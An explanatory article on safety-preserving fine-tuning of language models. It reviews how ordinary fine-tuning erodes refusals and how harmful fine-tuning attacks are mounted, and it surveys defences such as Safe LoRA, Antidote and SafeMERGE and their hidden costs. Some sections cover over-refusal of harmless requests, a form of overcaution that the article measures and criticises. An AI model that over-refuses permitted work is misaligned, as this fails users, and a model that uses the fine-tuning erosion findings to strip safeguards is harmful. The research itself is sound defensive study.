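# Hidden capability costs of safety-preserving fine-tuning methods

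## What are safety-preserving fine-tuning methods, and what would count as a hidden cost?

Safety-preserving fine-tuning methods adapt a language model to new data while keeping its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Organisations that need a model for a particular job usually take one that a developer has already trained and train it a little further on examples of the job, such as worked mathematics problems or past customer questions with their answers. That extra training often weakens the model's refusals, even when the examples contain nothing harmful. Since 2023 researchers have published dozens of methods for preventing or repairing this damage, and they usually report that the protected model stays about as useful as an unprotected one. How far that is true depends on which abilities they tested and which model they used for comparison.

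### Aligned models, fine-tuning and LoRA

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. According to *GradShield* (2026), the standard procedure is supervised training on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The result is an aligned model, which here means only that it follows ordinary instructions and refuses harmful ones.

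Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, each pairing a prompt with a desired answer. The algorithm starts from the aligned model's weights θ, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and looks for a change Δθ that makes the desired answers more probable. Formally, it minimizes the sum of −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ) over the examples. No term in that sum concerns refusals. Plain fine-tuning is this procedure with no measure added to protect safety.

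Full fine-tuning may change every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), is the common alternative that uses less memory. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8. At those sizes, a square weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while its two LoRA matrices hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, an engineer can add BA into W₀, and the finished model runs as fast as the original. The engineer can also keep BA separate and alter it before adding it,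 as several protective methods do.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two aligned models for one pass over Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, then gave each model 330 harmful requests. A GPT-4 judge gave its worst rating to 5.5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies before fine-tuning and 31.8% afterwards. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

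Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five passes over 100 Alpaca examples, and its harmful-response rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. LoRA only delayed the damage, with a rate of 2.4% after training on 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

This is partly because refusal depends heavily on how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the unaligned version of Llama-2-7B, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they forced each reply to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A developer can therefore make a model look safe largely by making such openings likely, and a small change in the weights can make them unlikely again.

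Guo and colleagues found that the internal signal for refusing still grows from layer to layer in the fine-tuned model, but the signal for complying now grows earlier and ends up stronger. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer state at the start of the reply with the aligned model's, they recovered 96.9% of the lost margin between refusing and complying. *DataShield* (2026) similarly concludes that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's perception of harm intact but raises its general readiness to comply.

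The decline is uneven. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B during training on 5,000 harmless examples. The weights drifted in the direction that training on harmful answers would have pushed them. Early in training they drifted fast, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the drift slowed, yet the score fell to below 1.

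Researchers disagree about how much the choice of training examples matters. Some earlier researchers attributed the damage to safety to a minority of unusual examples whose training signal conflicts with it. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. This generally reduced the damage, but harmful-response rates still exceeded 52% in every condition, so careful data selection is not enough on its own.

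These findings suggest that a small correction might restore refusals if the model's refusal mechanism survives and is merely overridden by a stronger signal. Guo and colleagues did bring the harmful-response rate to zero with ten safety examples after a 100-example fine-tuning run. But the findings also raise the concern that a correction that works by lowering the model's general readiness to comply may lower it for harmless requests too.

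Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always reduce safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model's harmful-response rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. In such cases, a safety-preserving method has less to repair, so any loss of usefulness it causes is harder to justify.

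### How the methods differ

Safety-preserving fine-tuning methods are usually classified by when they act. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sets out this classification, and *SLDR* (2026) still uses it. Methods that act before fine-tuning harden the aligned model so that later training does less damage. Those that act during fine-tuning change the training data or the training rule, and those that act afterwards repair the finished model.

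When a safety method is applied affects who bears its costs. A developer has to harden a model only once, as *Antibody* (2026) notes, but every model that customers later build on it starts without whatever ability the hardening removed. A repair after fine-tuning affects one customer's model at a time. Huang and colleagues explain that companies don't repeat the whole alignment process after fine-tuning because doing so for each request would be too expensive and might undo the improvement the customer paid for.

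The methods also differ in what they do to the model:

- Projection confines a weight update, or its effect on the model's internal signals, to chosen directions: Safe LoRA, after training, keeps the part of the update that lies in directions associated with safety, whereas SaLoRA, during training, confines the update's effect to directions at right angles to the safety-related ones, so that it disturbs those as little as possible.
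- Pruning sets selected weights to zero, as in Antidote, or deletes selected parts of the update, as in IRR.
- Regularization penalizes training for moving the model's weights or outputs too far from those of the aligned model; hardening methods such as Vaccine apply a related idea earlier, by training the model to keep refusing while its internal signals are disturbed.
- Safety examples are harmful requests paired with refusals, which methods such as SafeInstr mix into the task data.
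- A safety vector is a fixed adjustment that pushes the model toward refusal, which SafetyLock applies to the output of selected components inside the network.

New methods are still appearing in most of these groups. *Safety Direction Adapter* (November 2026) describes a training-free patch for models that have already been fine-tuned.

### Four things a method can damage

Task accuracy is the model's score on the task it was fine-tuned for. People fine-tune a model to raise this score. Huang and colleagues also use it to measure usefulness in their definition of a successful defense, which should keep performance on the user's task the same or similar.

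General capability covers everything else the model could do, including knowledge, reasoning, coding, writing and following instructions. A company that fine-tunes a model on insurance claims may still want it to draft a clear letter. Researchers often test general capability with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many subjects, but it doesn't cover all of these abilities.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because its wording resembles a harmful one. For example, a model over-refuses if it declines to explain how to kill a stalled computer process. Tests that contain only harmful requests cannot detect over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

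Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to a set of answers, about 80% of them are correct. Calibration can change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model chooses between two answers whose internal scores differ by 1, giving it 73% confidence in the higher-scoring one. If a protective method doubled all the scores, the model would choose the same answer with 88% confidence. An accuracy test would not detect this change, but a user who relies on confidence to decide which answers to check would check too few.

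A method can cause one of these losses without the others. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports tests of steering, which resembles the use of a safety vector because it adjusts a model's internal signals while the model runs. At the default strength, several forms of steering raised refusals on harmless prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points, while scores on MMLU and GSM8K barely changed. Some of the lighter interventions also lowered scores in coding and software tool use. Testing only knowledge and mathematics would not have revealed these losses.

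A hidden cost is a loss that the protective method causes but that its original evaluation could not detect. For example, *TamperBench* (2026) points out that the original evaluation of T-Vaccine, a later version of Vaccine, measured useful ability only through the tasks used for later fine-tuning, so it would have missed a decline in the hardened model's general knowledge before that stage. In 2023, Qi and colleagues had already called a thorough examination of the trade-off between safety and usefulness crucial, but they left it to later work.

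### The share of the gain kept

To measure any of these losses one needs three models: the aligned model from which fine-tuning starts, the plainly fine-tuned model, and the protected model. For task accuracy, a single number relates them:

share of the gain kept = (protected − aligned) / (plain − aligned)

Suppose an aligned model assigns the right billing code to 40% of medical records. Plain fine-tuning raises that to 60%, while fine-tuning with a safety-preserving method raises it to 55%. The safety-preserving method therefore keeps (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 75%, of the gain. The five-point difference may look minor in a table of results, but it is a quarter of the improvement from plain fine-tuning.

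In practice, the same method can keep very different shares of the gain from fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GSM8K. The aligned model scored 45.94% before fine-tuning and 68.46% after plain fine-tuning. They saved many protected versions with different settings and lengths of training. The safest scored 49.73%, which keeps about 17% of the gain, and the most accurate scored 67.78%, which keeps about 97%. The harmful-response rate was 2.50% for the safest version, 3.18% for the most accurate and 6.93% for plain fine-tuning. Most of the apparent accuracy loss from Safe LoRA in this case came from choosing a version by safety alone.

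The ratio becomes unreliable when plain fine-tuning gains little. On ARC, a set of school science questions, plain fine-tuning raised the larger Qwen model in the same study from 86.38% to 91.00%, and its safest protected version scored 91.52%. By the formula, the protected version kept 111% of the gain, but the surplus amounts to two of the test's 389 questions. The ratio has no useful meaning when plain fine-tuning brings no gain, which is often the case for general capability, over-refusal and calibration. Simple differences between the models are more useful there.

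### Two baselines

One can compare the protected model's score with either the aligned model's or the plainly fine-tuned model's, and one comparison may show a loss while the other shows a gain. The table shows the safest Safe LoRA version alongside a result from Guo and colleagues. They tried to protect Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during full fine-tuning on 100 examples by using ASAM, a training rule that favours solutions less sensitive to small weight changes.

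| Measure and method | Aligned | Plain | Protected | Protected minus aligned | Protected minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy on GSM8K, Safe LoRA (Vishnubhotla and colleagues) | 45.94 | 68.46 | 49.73 | +3.79 | −18.73 |
| General knowledge on MMLU, ASAM (Guo and colleagues) | 68.64 | 55.01 | 59.59 | −9.05 | +4.58 |

Safe LoRA seems to improve performance when compared with the aligned model, but it scores almost 19 points lower than plain fine-tuning. With ASAM, the model scored nine points lower on general knowledge than the aligned model, but plain fine-tuning would have lowered the score by nearly fourteen, so ASAM reduced the loss rather than causing it.

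The comparison with plain fine-tuning isolates the effect of the protective method, and a hidden cost in the strict sense must appear in that comparison. The comparison with the aligned model shows what the owner gives up by fine-tuning with protection instead of leaving the model alone. Over-refusal shows why both are necessary. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can reduce over-refusal. If a repair brought over-refusal back to its old level, the model would look unchanged from the aligned model, but users would have lost an improvement that plain fine-tuning had given them.

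The plain run must also match the protected one in everything except the protection. After 5,000 examples, the Llama model of Guo and colleagues scored 27.97% on MMLU with full fine-tuning and 65.30% with LoRA. A protective method that uses LoRA would therefore seem to preserve much more knowledge than full fine-tuning, even if LoRA alone accounted for the difference. For hardening methods, the plain run must start from the ordinary aligned model. If it started from the hardened model, both runs would include the damage from hardening, and subtracting one score from the other would cancel it out.

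## What do the papers proposing these methods measure?

Researchers who propose a safety-preserving method usually evaluate it by harmful-response rate and task accuracy, neither of which measures over-refusal or calibration. Task accuracy reflects general capability only to the extent that the task requires it, so the losses researchers detect depend largely on the task they choose.

### The standard pair of scores

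In the procedure described in the survey by Huang and colleagues, a researcher fine-tunes an aligned model on task examples, often mixing in harmful questions with harmful answers to imitate a careless or hostile customer. If the protective method acts after fine-tuning, the researcher applies it next. The researcher then tests the finished model on harmful requests that it did not see in training and on the task itself.

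Some research groups score replies to harmful requests with a moderation model that marks each reply as safe or unsafe, some ask GPT-4 to rate harmfulness on a five-point scale, and others search for refusal phrases. The survey describes GPT-4 scoring as accurate but expensive, and adds that reviewers are less likely to question it. Task accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on tasks that have them, and usually an average grade from GPT-4 on other tasks.

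The survey lists eleven benchmarks, of which four supply harmful requests and seven measure usefulness. None consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and none measures confidence. MMLU is among the seven, but the survey classes it under fine-tuning accuracy, so there is no separate category for abilities outside the fine-tuning task. Tiansheng Huang, the survey's first author, also led the work on Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and Antidote, so the survey's classification partly reflects one group's own practice.

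### What the usual tasks can detect

In SST2, a model labels short pieces of film reviews as positive or negative. The score measures whether the model has learned to give the right label in the expected form, but the task requires no writing or multi-step reasoning. Scores barely change even when training changes a model drastically. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on SST2 examples alone and on a mixture in which half the examples were harmful. The harmful-response rate rose from 52.3% with SST2 alone to 80.2% with the mixture, while SST2 accuracy fell only from 95.87% to 93.69%.

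GSM8K's math problems are a more sensitive test, because a mistake at any step usually makes the final answer wrong. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it will solve about 90% of five-step problems. If a protective method lowers the success rate per step to 93%, the model will solve only about 70% of them. The same change would lower its score on one-step problems by only five points. But GSM8K tests little factual knowledge or writing ability.

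AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to grade how helpful a model's replies to open-ended instructions are. Vague or clumsy answers can lower the score, and so can needless refusals if the instructions include requests that provoke them. Because the result is a single average, a reader cannot tell whether a lower score comes from worse writing or from more refusals. The Antidote experiments used only 122 AlpacaEval questions, too few to separate methods that differ by a point or two.

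*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) scored 200 dialogue summaries by Rouge-1, which counts the single words shared by a summary and a reference summary. If the reference reads "Anna will come to dinner" and the model writes "Anna will not come to dinner", the model scores 0.91 out of 1. Rouge-1 can show that a model has stopped producing the right kind of summary, but it is a poor guide to whether its summaries are true.

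### What individual papers report

The table compares the main evaluations in four papers that propose repairs for models that have already been fine-tuned. The first two are Safe LoRA and Antidote. The third, *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), blends selected layers of a fine-tuned LoRA update with layers from a separately trained safe one. The fourth is *Safety Direction Adapter*, the training-free patch from 2026.

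| Paper | Models | Task accuracy | General capability | Over-refusal | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA (Hsu and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma | Dialogue summaries | MT-Bench, in some experiments | No | No |
| Antidote (Huang and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B | SST2, AGNews, GSM8K, AlpacaEval | No | No | No |
| SafeMERGE (Djuhera and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K, PubMedQA, three telecommunications sets | MMLU, IFEval | No | No |
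| *Safety Direction Adapter* | Public fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters | No | MMLU, BIG-bench Hard | Three sets of harmless requests | No |

Two of the four papers test general capability throughout, and a third, Safe LoRA, does so in some experiments. One paper tests over-refusal, and none tests calibration. Four papers are too few to show how common these tests are in the field.

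Safe LoRA's entry is partial because Hsu and colleagues ran MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, only on models trained on Alpaca or on purely harmful examples. They tested the models trained to summarize dialogues, which are closest to a real customer's, only on summarization.

After every main experiment, Djuhera and colleagues tested knowledge with MMLU and the ability to obey checkable instructions, such as a word limit, with IFEval. *Safety Direction Adapter* has the widest coverage of the four papers, with 15 benchmarks and 12,538 prompts, of which 2,137 are harmless requests meant to expose over-refusal. Its checkpoints include models that other developers fine-tuned for jobs such as function calling, in which a model issues commands to other software. However, no benchmark tests whether these models can still do those jobs after the patch, a measurement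 that the other three papers treat as basic.

*TamperBench* also compares published evaluations, covering four methods that harden a model before release: Vaccine, TAR, RR and LAT. No usefulness test appears in all four evaluations. Vaccine's developers used SST2, TAR's used MMLU, and RR's used a collection called OpenLLM. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published scores which method reduces usefulness least.

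*Safety Direction Adapter* also rates papers on related methods by whether they report over-refusal or capability together with success in preventing misuse. It rates Antidote and IRR "No", and it rates SafetyLock, InferAligner (which steers a model while it runs) and RESTA (which adds a safety vector to the weights) "Rare". These are qualitative ratings by the developers of a competing method, so they are weaker evidence than a count of tests would be. The rating for Antidote agrees with the table above.

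### How narrow tests hide losses

On an easy task, a protected model can lose a good deal of ability and still score near the top. The Antidote experiments show this clearly with LDIFS, a regularization method that penalizes changes in the model's internal signals. The table compares accuracy on the four tasks under plain fine-tuning, LDIFS and Antidote.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | LDIFS | Antidote |
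|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 95.18 | 93.23 | 93.35 |
| AGNews | 92.70 | 87.10 | 88.00 |
| GSM8K | 21.90 | 6.10 | 16.10 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.27 | 39.81 | 41.83 |

LDIFS lowered accuracy by about two points on SST2, but on GSM8K the model lost 72% of its correct answers. The loss from Antidote also depends on the task. The Antidote paper's introduction reports a loss of up to 1.83%, which is the SST2 result, but accuracy fell by 5.8 points on GSM8K, even though the researchers pruned a smaller share of the weights for that task.

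A test can also be too hard to reveal a loss. In the SafeMERGE experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 23.6% on MMLU before any fine-tuning. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. None of the methods lowered the model's score by more than 0.7 points, but the score was already so close to chance that it could hardly have shown a loss. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that every method they compared preserves general reasoning. Their results for the other three models, which scored between 63% and 69% before fine-tuning, are much better evidence for that.

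Losses are also easy to miss when the test resembles the training data. A model fine-tuned on GSM8K problems is usually tested on GSM8K, which has the same kinds of questions and the same answer format. If a protective method damaged the model's arithmetic beforehand, fine-tuning may have restored it. Damage to its knowledge of law or its ability to write code would remain, and the test would not detect it, because GSM8K covers neither. This matters most for hardening methods, and *TamperBench* found large losses of general knowledge in some hardened models.

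A protective method can also do better than ordinary fine-tuning on tests outside the training data. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its MT-Bench score fell from 6.31 to 4.54. With Safe LoRA, the score was 6.34, so the method had prevented a loss of general ability, which a harmful-response rate does not measure, as well as a loss of safety.

Even *Safety Direction Adapter* only partly avoids testing on data that resembles its training data. It uses about 60% of each benchmark's prompts to find the safety direction and reports results on the remaining 40%. No prompt is used for both, but both sets come from the same benchmarks. A patch could learn what harmless requests look like in those benchmarks and do worse on real users' requests.

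The choice of settings can make a method look cheaper than it is. Lisa alternates between training on safety examples and training on task data, with a penalty for moving too far at each turn. In the Antidote experiments it seemed almost free on SST2 with the default of 5,000 training examples, but it was ruinous with fewer:

| Training examples | Plain fine-tuning | Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.20 | 26.72 |
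| 1,000 | 94.72 | 33.72 |
| 2,000 | 94.27 | 49.54 |
| 3,000 | 94.50 | 91.17 |
| 5,000 | 95.18 | 93.23 |

Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so the lowest scores probably mean the model often failed to produce a label. A method that lowers the score by two points in the default test would give a customer with 1,000 labelled reviews a useless classifier. Rivalry probably doesn't explain the result, since Tiansheng Huang led the work on both methods.

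The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, matters as much. Huang and colleagues varied it on GSM8K. At a rate of 0.00001, Lisa lowered the harmful-response rate from 80.1% to 64.4%, but also lowered accuracy from 23.1% to 13.6%. At 0.001, it did not reduce accuracy but barely protected the model, with a harmful-response rate of 77.3% against 79.8% for plain fine-tuning. Lisa never gave both substantial protection and full accuracy on this task. An easy task can hide this conflict, because a model can learn it at a rate too low for harder tasks. The survey used a learning rate of 0.00001 for its own SST2 demonstrations, partly because the model learned the task well at that rate without a large increase in harmful responses.

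Researchers also have to choose how strongly a protective method acts. SafeMERGE merges a layer when its similarity to a safety-related direction falls below a threshold. Djuhera and colleagues compared thresholds by their scores on GSM8K and on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, and then reported the same scores as results. This favours the method, even if unintentionally. If ten settings are equally good and their scores differ only by independent random errors, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. The bias is smaller when all the settings are tested on the same questions, as they are here, but it could still affect a result such as SafeMERGE's 0.26-point lead over plain fine-tuning with Llama-3.1. This is somewhat less of a concern because Djuhera and colleagues report similar results on other tasks and a second set of harmful requests,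 and found that good thresholds stayed within a fairly narrow range.

Hsu and colleagues similarly recommend projecting about 11% of the layers for Llama-2 and 35% for Llama-3 to best balance safety and usefulness, and finding that balance requires measuring both. With these settings and some harmful examples in the training data, Safe LoRA lowered the summary score by 0.87 points for Llama-2 and 0.33 for Llama-3. For Gemma, an appendix reports a drop of 3.46 points, from 49.95% to 46.49%. A reader of only the main text would expect a much smaller drop on a new model.

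Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *LANGUAGE MODELS ARE HOMER SIMPSON!*, tested RESTA more strictly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets, covering programming, mathematics and general instructions in three languages, and used the same strength of safety vector for all of them. They note that adjusting the strength for each task could improve the balance. A fixed strength gives a better indication of what a user could expect on a new dataset.

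### Why researchers test so little

The researchers have reasons to use the two standard scores. The survey considers a company that fine-tunes models for paying customers and is responsible for what the models produce. The company needs a model to do the customer's job and refuse harmful requests, and the scores match those needs. They work well for a customer who wants a sentiment classifier but poorly for one who wants a support assistant, which will get unexpected questions and whose users will notice if it refuses harmless ones.

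Another reason is that, as Djuhera and colleagues point out, each additional task or model requires more fine-tuning and more safety testing. *TamperBench* supports six capability benchmarks, but its experiments used only one, a 560-question sample of MMLU-Pro, to save computing time. The extra work explains the absence of over-refusal tests less well, since these need no further training. Hsu and colleagues scored replies to harmful requests by searching for phrases that mark a refusal. Running the same search on replies to a few hundred harmless requests would have given them a rough over-refusal rate.

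Djuhera and colleagues also kept to models and datasets from earlier studies so that readers could compare the results. This works when groups use the same tests, but according to the survey, papers use very different fine-tuning tasks. Reusing a narrow test also leaves the same capabilities unmeasured in each paper.

Some researchers expect broader tests to find little loss of capability. Djuhera and colleagues interpret their MMLU and IFEval scores as confirming that safety methods mainly change when a model refuses and leave its knowledge and reasoning intact. If they are right, a cost would most likely appear as over-refusal, which their evaluation did not measure.

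*TamperBench* gives statistical evidence for using a single capability test. In its experiments, when a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. MMLU-Pro is therefore a reasonable way to detect severe, general damage. However, these percentages do not show how often coding or conversation gets worse while MMLU-Pro stays steady, which one would need to know to rule out hidden costs. They also come from models tested after attempts to remove their safeguards, and such attempts may damage abilities more evenly than protective methods do.

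## Does projecting weight updates lower task performance?

Projecting weight updates usually lowers accuracy on the fine-tuning task. The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of the gain from fine-tuning, though accuracy rose in a few tests. Most of the evidence concerns Safe LoRA, which several groups have tested. The loss tends to be larger when the method removes more of the update, and even larger when the user chooses the final model by its safety score alone.

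### How Safe LoRA works

Safe LoRA needs two versions of a model: the aligned one, and the unaligned one from which the developer made it. Many developers of open models publish both. For each weight matrix that LoRA adapts, Hsu and colleagues subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

They treat the directions in V as safety-related. V also contains everything else the model learned between the two versions, such as how to follow instructions and hold a conversation. From V they build a projection matrix:

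Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Multiplying a LoRA update ΔW by Ĉ keeps the part of the update that lies in V's directions and deletes the rest. Safe LoRA then compares the update with its projection:

similarity = ⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ × ‖ĈΔW‖)

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two matrices, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with ĈΔW. Otherwise it leaves ΔW unchanged.

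Suppose V covers only some of the possible directions, and a layer's update has a component of size 3 within them and a component of size 10 at right angles to them. The similarity is 3/√(3² + 10²), or about 0.29. Hsu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.35 for Llama-2, so Safe LoRA would replace this update with its projection, removing the component of size 10. With an exact projection, the similarity equals the fraction of the update's length that survives, so every layer Safe LoRA changes at this threshold loses at least 65% of its update's length. The method changed only 7 layers of Llama-2, about 11% of those that LoRA had adapted.

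By default, Hsu and colleagues replace Ĉ with an approximation that takes 0.0086 seconds to compute instead of 2.17:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

This matrix multiplies the update's component in each direction by a factor that is larger where alignment changed the weights more, so it is not strictly a projection. The factors add up to ‖V‖, so in a layer 4,096 wide their average is ‖V‖/4,096. Unless ‖V‖ is in the thousands, most of the update shrinks to a small fraction of its size, and the layer's weights end up close to their values before fine-tuning.

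The exact formula can have the opposite problem of changing nothing. If V is square and invertible, as the difference between two trained square matrices normally is, Ĉ is the identity matrix. The exact version did restore safety in the experiments, so the computed matrix was evidently not the identity, perhaps because of rounding errors in the inversion.

Some of the original results look as if projection simply undid the fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues projected every layer of the models they had trained on 100 harmful examples. Llama-2 then failed to refuse 3.03% of harmful requests, the same rate as the aligned model, and its MT-Bench score for conversation returned almost to the aligned model's. With Llama-3, the same training had raised the MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85, and projection removed this gain along with the safety damage, lowering the score to 5.05.

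### The cost in the original tests

The main figures on how Safe LoRA affects task performance come from models fine-tuned to summarize dialogues. The table gives their Rouge-1 scores, and the last column is derived from the other three.

| Model and training data | Aligned | Plain | Safe LoRA | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, with harmful examples | 34 | 50.66 | 49.79 | 95% |
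| Llama-2, harmless only | 34 | 49.57 | 50.96 | 109% |
| Llama-3, with harmful examples | 28.66 | 49.37 | 49.04 | 98% |
| Llama-3, harmless only | 28.66 | 49.04 | 47.64 | 93% |
| Gemma, with harmful examples | 32.38 | 49.95 | 46.49 | 80% |

There were only 200 test summaries, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

The fourth row is the most relevant to a customer with harmless data. Safe LoRA lowered Llama-3's score by 1.4 points and barely improved safety, because there was little safety damage to repair. The share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 7.27% to 6.97%, a difference of one request out of 330.

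Hsu and colleagues also found that projecting more layers generally makes the summaries worse. Yet when half of the training data was harmful and they projected 34 layers, the score was 49.71, compared with 48.24 for plain fine-tuning. Even a lot of projection seems to do little harm to summarization. The aligned model can probably summarize a dialogue already, and training may mostly teach it the length and style of the reference summaries, which could require updating only a few layers. Other tasks might depend on more of the update.

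### Gentler and earlier projection

SafeMERGE uses the same similarity test as Safe LoRA but does less to the layers that fail it. In each of these layers, Djuhera and colleagues blend the task update with the separately trained safe one:

ΔW_merged = αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

With α at 0.7, the layer keeps 70% of its task update in every direction. In tests on GSM8K, Llama-2 scored 22.67% before fine-tuning, 27.37% after plain fine-tuning, 26.15% with Safe LoRA and 26.96% with SafeMERGE. Safe LoRA kept 74% of the gain from fine-tuning, and SafeMERGE kept 91%. *CSULoRA* (2026) describes another method, which leaves the part of the update inside the safety-related directions unchanged and smoothly shrinks the rest instead of deleting it.

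Other methods apply the constraint during training, so that the model can learn the task around it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, add a penalty to the training objective:

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

Here C projects onto the alignment directions, computed from the aligned and unaligned weights as in Safe LoRA. The penalty grows with the size of the part of the update outside those directions. A larger λ makes the constraint stricter, but training can still move the weights in a penalized direction if that improves task performance enough.

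In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) use the model's layer outputs, rather than the difference between two sets of weights, to choose which directions to block. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the aligned model and find the 32 main directions of each layer's output. They then insert a fixed matrix, I − UUᵀ, after the LoRA matrices, where the columns of U are those directions. Whatever LoRA learns, its contribution to the layer's output has no component in them. In a layer 4,096 wide, this rules out less than 1% of the output dimensions.

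Null-space projection applies a similar idea to a layer's inputs. The null space of a set of inputs consists of the directions orthogonal to all of them. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes *GuardSpace*, in which a layer's weights are W′ + BAP, where P projects onto the null space of the inputs X that a set of harmful prompts produces. Since PX = 0, BAPX is also zero, so the layer responds to those prompts as it did before fine-tuning. The hope is that other harmful prompts produce similar inputs, and that inputs from ordinary tasks have large enough components in the null space to train B and A.

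### An independent retest of Safe LoRA

In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada published a broader test of Safe LoRA. They used instruction-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion. They chose four tasks whose answers a program can check: GSM8K, the school science questions of ARC, the harder science questions of Science10k, and BoolQ, which asks true-or-false questions about a passage.

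For each model and task, they trained LoRA in four settings, with a rank of 16 or 64 and updates to either all the linear layers or only two kinds of attention matrix. They trained each setting for five epochs, or passes over the data, and saved a checkpoint after each epoch, for a total of 20 checkpoints per model and task. Projecting the checkpoints with Safe LoRA required no further training.

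Their safety test used 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections, and Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, classified each reply as safe or unsafe. For plain LoRA, they chose the most accurate checkpoint. For Safe LoRA, they chose both the most accurate and the safest. Each table cell gives accuracy, then the harmful-response rate, both in percent.

| Task | Model | Aligned | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
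|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-1B | 9.70 / 9.39 | 35.78 / 11.23 | 32.68 / 7.23 | 31.08 / 5.74 |
| GSM8K | Llama-8B | 45.94 / 5.11 | 68.46 / 6.93 | 67.78 / 3.18 | 49.73 / 2.50 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-4B | 57.70 / 27.01 | 72.78 / 8.46 | 79.08 / 6.94 | 78.09 / 6.59 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-8B | 44.43 / 6.80 | 76.80 / 7.03 | 81.58 / 5.86 | 70.96 / 5.11 |
| Science10k | Llama-1B | 26.13 / 9.39 | 55.40 / 10.76 | 47.40 / 8.27 | 46.33 / 5.98 |
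| Science10k | Llama-8B | 48.07 / 5.11 | 74.07 / 3.62 | 69.93 / 6.72 | 67.73 / 3.29 |
| Science10k | Qwen-4B | 29.47 / 27.01 | 75.27 / 14.15 | 76.80 / 8.31 | 76.80 / 8.31 |
| Science10k | Qwen-8B | 23.73 / 6.80 | 77.73 / 5.71 | 75.93 / 9.74 | 67.80 / 6.57 |
| ARC | Llama-1B | 19.28 / 9.39 | 68.64 / 10.65 | 67.61 / 4.77 | 63.50 / 3.06 |
| ARC | Llama-8B | 76.35 / 5.11 | 85.60 / 6.51 | 85.60 / 5.17 | 82.78 / 1.75 |
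| ARC | Qwen-4B | 78.15 / 27.01 | 86.89 / 48.74 | 85.86 / 5.75 | 84.83 / 4.48 |
| ARC | Qwen-8B | 86.38 / 6.80 | 91.00 / 35.76 | 91.77 / 18.62 | 91.52 / 18.33 |
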